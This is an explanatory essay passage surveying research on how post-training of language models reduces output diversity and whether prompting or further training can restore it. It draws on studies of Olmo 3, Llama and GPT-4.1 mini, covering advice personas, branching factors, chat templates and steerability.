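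Kumar and colleagues used another model to classify the replies. It labelled 46% of human replies as Healers, compared with 91% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of personas was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models. However, the human replies came from many Reddit users, and a single human adviser might also favour one approach.

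The same researchers tracked the change through the training of Olmo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of Healers rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell slightly to 74.0% in the final Instruct model. Most of the shift came during SFT, before preference training. The share of Healers rose in the ratings of all three judge models, but the overall diversity of personas fell in the ratings of only one.

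The base model's variety wasn't much use to people seeking advice. Its choice of persona matched the human reply only slightly more often than chance, and this stayed true after each stage of training. The base model wrote fewer comforting replies than the trained versions, but it wasn't noticeably better at distinguishing people who needed comfort from those who needed a challenge.

Kumar and colleagues then trained the Instruct model to imitate human replies. This raised the effective number of personas from 2.33 to at least 4.08, about the human level, but many of the new replies were cynical or encouraged people to avoid their problems. In a study, 178 raters ranked the imitation models above Instruct only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want immediately and for what would help in the longer term. So the uniform reassurance came partly from making the advice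 better.

A different approach also improved the advice. It used human replies to guide the choice of stance, let the model write the advice itself, and then applied reinforcement learning for quality. Another 159 raters liked the resulting model's advice about as much as Instruct's at first reading and expected it to be more helpful in the longer term, but thought it more likely to do harm.

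## Is the lost variety gone, or only harder to reach?

A model that answers 97 almost every time might still give the other hundred integers with the right prompt. If it can, then in simulator theory's terms the model still holds its other simulacra and training has only changed the default; otherwise, training has removed some of the variety. In janus's own tests, text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session, which suggests that the variety was still there for that task.

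Both answers are hard to establish. Failing to find a prompt that restores the variety doesn't prove that none exists. With a KL penalty, every response keeps some probability at the optimum, so "gone" can only mean too unlikely for any reasonable prompt to bring out. A prompt that succeeds may supply the variety itself. A user who asks for 42 and then for 33 gets two different integers even from a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Giving a particular answer on request and varying without instructions are different abilities, and most experiments test only one of them.

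### Narrow text inside the base model

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, argue that tuning mostly leads a model into narrow continuations that its base version already had. They measure narrowness with the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely choices per token that would give the same entropy. If responses to a prompt have N tokens and a total entropy of H, the branching factor is

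$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

Like average token entropy, this measure barely changes when a model repeats the same ending. In the earlier example of two story-writing models, it is 3.00 for the model that always ends with a wedding and 3.03 for the model with ten possible endings.

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the tuned models. At the start of a response they could be ten times as high, at 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one. This helps explain why changing the sampling settings has so little effect on tuned models. From the most cautious setting to the most permissive, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

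They also measured the branching factor for stories at each stage of a public training pipeline that, unlike Olmo 3's, included PPO. SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and then applying either DPO or PPO lowered it to 2.17. In the earlier Olmo 2 family, SFT had the larger effect in the model with 7 billion parameters, but DPO did in the one with 13 billion.

To test their explanation, Yang and colleagues had the base Llama-3-70B answer requests. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these words came near the beginning of the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly. A few typical assistant words, such as "Sure", seem to be enough to put a base model into a narrow style. Some of the drop may come from the procedure itself, since it replaces the base model's choices where that model is least certain.

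This experiment narrows a base model, and widening a tuned one could be much harder. The study came closest to testing that when it replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor rose sharply in both base and tuned models, then fell again as they continued. But a model has more plausible next tokens after gibberish anyway, so the rise doesn't show that a tuned model could have given more varied replies to the original request.

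### Can a prompted base model pass for a tuned one?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared whole answers. They gave Llama-2-7B and its chat version 434 short questions on disputed topics and 50 broader questions, and drew five answers to each. On the disputed questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long, and most presented both sides, while the base model's usually presented only one. Some of the variety that had been spread across the base model's answers therefore appeared within single answers from the chat model.

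Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the base model's answers. It tended to rate answers as unhelpful when they contained information that the chat model left out, so the researchers found little evidence that tuning suppresses useful content. That is reassuring for questions where one long answer can cover several perspectives, but not for requests for a single choice, such as a random number or a heroine's name, because a model can't answer those by listing all the options.

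In their other experiment, they tried to make base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral write like the tuned versions by changing only the prompt. The best prompts included example answers from the tuned model and a summary of its answer to the question being asked. With these prompts, the closest of five base-model answers to the broader questions overlapped by 0.33 with the tuned Llama's answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two of the tuned model's own answers. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

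The comparison is generous because it sets the best of five attempts against an average, and because the summary gives away much of the content. Prompts without such hints produced a weaker match. Still, the results suggest that a base model can produce most of its tuned model's answers, as expected if training selects among existing behaviours. They don't show whether the tuned model can still produce the full range of the base model's answers, which is what a user of the tuned model would want to know.

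### Leaving out the chat format

Chat models normally receive each request inside a template, with special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, the same requests in the full template and as bare instructions.

Instructions given without the template produced more varied responses in 41 of 45 comparisons, which covered nine tasks for each model. On one set of short stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's continuations doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. In another test, a request for random news produced overwhelmingly science stories with the template, but without it the request also produced stories on subjects such as sport, health and politics.

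One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had SFT but no preference training. Its responses to the same story task were already more varied, and the bare instruction still raised the distance from 0.39 to 0.56. So the template can trigger habits that a model learned from SFT alone. Replacing the special markers with meaningless strings, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only part of the variety. The model seems to respond to the general look of a conversation, which fits janus's finding that Python code worked less well inside a chat.

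This evidence gives some support to the view that the variety is only harder to reach, because the model is a tuned one and only the prompt changes. But comparing a tuned model with itself doesn't show how much of the base model's variety has come back. Some of the added distance could also come from off-task responses. Yun and colleagues found that keeping the format used in training mattered for mathematics problems and for instructions with checkable requirements, but made little difference on tests of knowledge. Changing the format also doesn't always help, since suppressing Olmo 3's written reasoning restored no diversity on most tasks.

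### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for much of the narrowing, proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling to get around it. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one has to produce four others when asked for five.

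Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared list requests with and without probabilities, using both its own wording and the original method's. The table gives coverage on simple questions when the model could give up to 50 answers. Coverage appears to be the share of a question's acceptable answers that the model listed.

| Model and wording | List only | List with probabilities |
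| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, new wording | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama 8B, original wording | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, new wording | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, original wording | 68.1% | 68.6% |

Changing the wording mattered more than adding probabilities. In all of these conditions, a single answer covered only 6.09%. So both tuned models could still produce most of the acceptable answers to simple questions, and a plain request was enough to get them.

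Asking for a list forces some variety, however, because each item has to differ from the ones before it. The lists may still vary little from one request to the next. If a model writes the same five jokes every time, drawing one at random gives an entropy of at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, no matter how many times the user asks. Asking for a list is also much more practical for fifty short answers than for fifty stories.

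### Training a model to take one side

The best evidence of a real loss comes from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026). The paper distinguishes default collapse, in which a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when explicitly asked. For example, a model that suggests recipes with meat by default but still gives vegan ones to anybody who mentions being vegan would have a narrow default but no loss of steerability.

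Their experiments used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which makes twelve runs. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out about half of the questions, including all those about work and family, for testing.

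The researchers counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching action whichever end it was told to favour. They also measured recognition by describing one end and asking the model which action fitted it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 before training, after SFT towards one side, and after a further round of training described in the next part.

| Stage | Picks the trained side by default | Steerable | Recognizes both sides |
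| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The 50% comes from averaging runs in opposite directions.) After SFT, the model almost always chose the trained side, even with emphatic instructions in the prompt to choose the other one.

The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 was neutral. When the prompt asked for the side Llama had been trained against, its average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. That is still on the requested side of neutral, so Llama could argue for an option it had almost stopped picking. The near-total loss therefore depends partly on the two-option format, which was also used in training.

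With DPO, the loss of steerability depended strongly on β. (Dierking and colleagues use the symbol for its reciprocal.) GPT-4.1 mini's steerability stayed above 80% with a β of 2 but fell below 25% with a β of 0.05, a value in the range that Slocum and colleagues call typical. The RLHF results are less consistent. A weaker penalty sped up the loss of steerability on multiple-choice questions, but in free text the loss increased with the length of training. The models with a β of 0.001 ended with an average steerability of 5.38 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.31 at a β of 0.1.

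### Failing to recognize a view

A model that does not answer from a requested view might be unable to tell which answer fits that view, or it might recognize the answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures on multiple-choice questions coincided with recognition failures. In a smaller set of cases, the model recognized both sides but still chose the one favored by its training.

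They then trained the final Llama models only to say which action matched a description. Steerability rose to 95%, although this training included no requests to adopt a view, and the models' default answers mostly stayed on the side they had earlier been trained to take. Steerability also recovered on work and family, which neither round of training had covered. This suggests that one-sided SFT had left much of the relevant knowledge in place, but that the models could no longer connect a description of a view to the matching answer.

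The recovery doesn't prove that the lost ability was only hidden. Both measures ended above their original levels, so the new training also taught the model something. The training prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks.

In a second experiment, which used political survey questions, SFT towards one group's opinions lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. A decline in recognition therefore can't explain this loss of steerability. Further recognition training raised both to about 65%, so recognizing a view evidently does help a model to adopt it.

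On the value questions, the opposing answers were practically unreachable through prompts alone, but a developer could restore them with a little more training. Whether the lost variety is gone or only harder to reach therefore depends on what access someone has to the model.

Dierking and colleagues also tried to prevent default collapse during training. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and the objective includes a second penalty for departing from that mix. If the target is an even split but one perspective earns 1 more point of reward, the other disappears under ordinary RLHF as β approaches zero. With a second penalty of weight 1, the higher-scoring perspective's share levels off at e/(1 + e), or 73%.

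In two preliminary runs, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target, reducing the KL divergence from 0.58 to 0.24 in one and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. But it matches the mix across many questions taken together, so a model could still answer each question the same way every time. It is not yet known whether the method preserves steerability.

### Ordinary tuning and one-sided tuning

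The evidence that variety remains comes mostly from models with ordinary post-training and from open-ended requests, such as stories, news and simple questions with many answers. Dierking and colleagues' evidence of loss comes mostly from two-option questions, asked after training models for three passes on a few hundred examples that all favour the same side. They say that their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training usually combines many objectives and values. At least one of the models they started from, GPT-4.1 mini, had already gone through OpenAI's post-training, so its results show the effect of further training rather than of turning a base model into an assistant.

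The two sets of results are compatible if moderate training changes a model's default output but leaves the alternatives reachable by prompting, while longer training towards one side makes some of them unreachable. I find this the most plausible reading, but the evidence for the claim about moderate training is incomplete. Yang and Lake's experiments start from base models, and the prompts that widen a tuned model's range haven't been shown to restore all of the base model's spread.

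There is also some evidence of loss under ordinary training. According to Dierking and colleagues, *Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen and colleagues, found that released instruction-tuned models are less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks. A better test would be to take an open model with a public base version, search for the prompts that make the tuned version's responses most varied, and compare the two versions on the same requests, counting only good responses.

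Variety that only a special prompt can bring out may still be lost in later training. Reinforcement learning rewards the responses a model samples, so it can't reinforce a good method the model never samples. *PRISM* (2026) therefore trains a model to give different kinds of answers on demand before reinforcement learning begins. It reports that this preserved diversity during later training on mathematics and code, whereas models that started from standard SFT collapsed.
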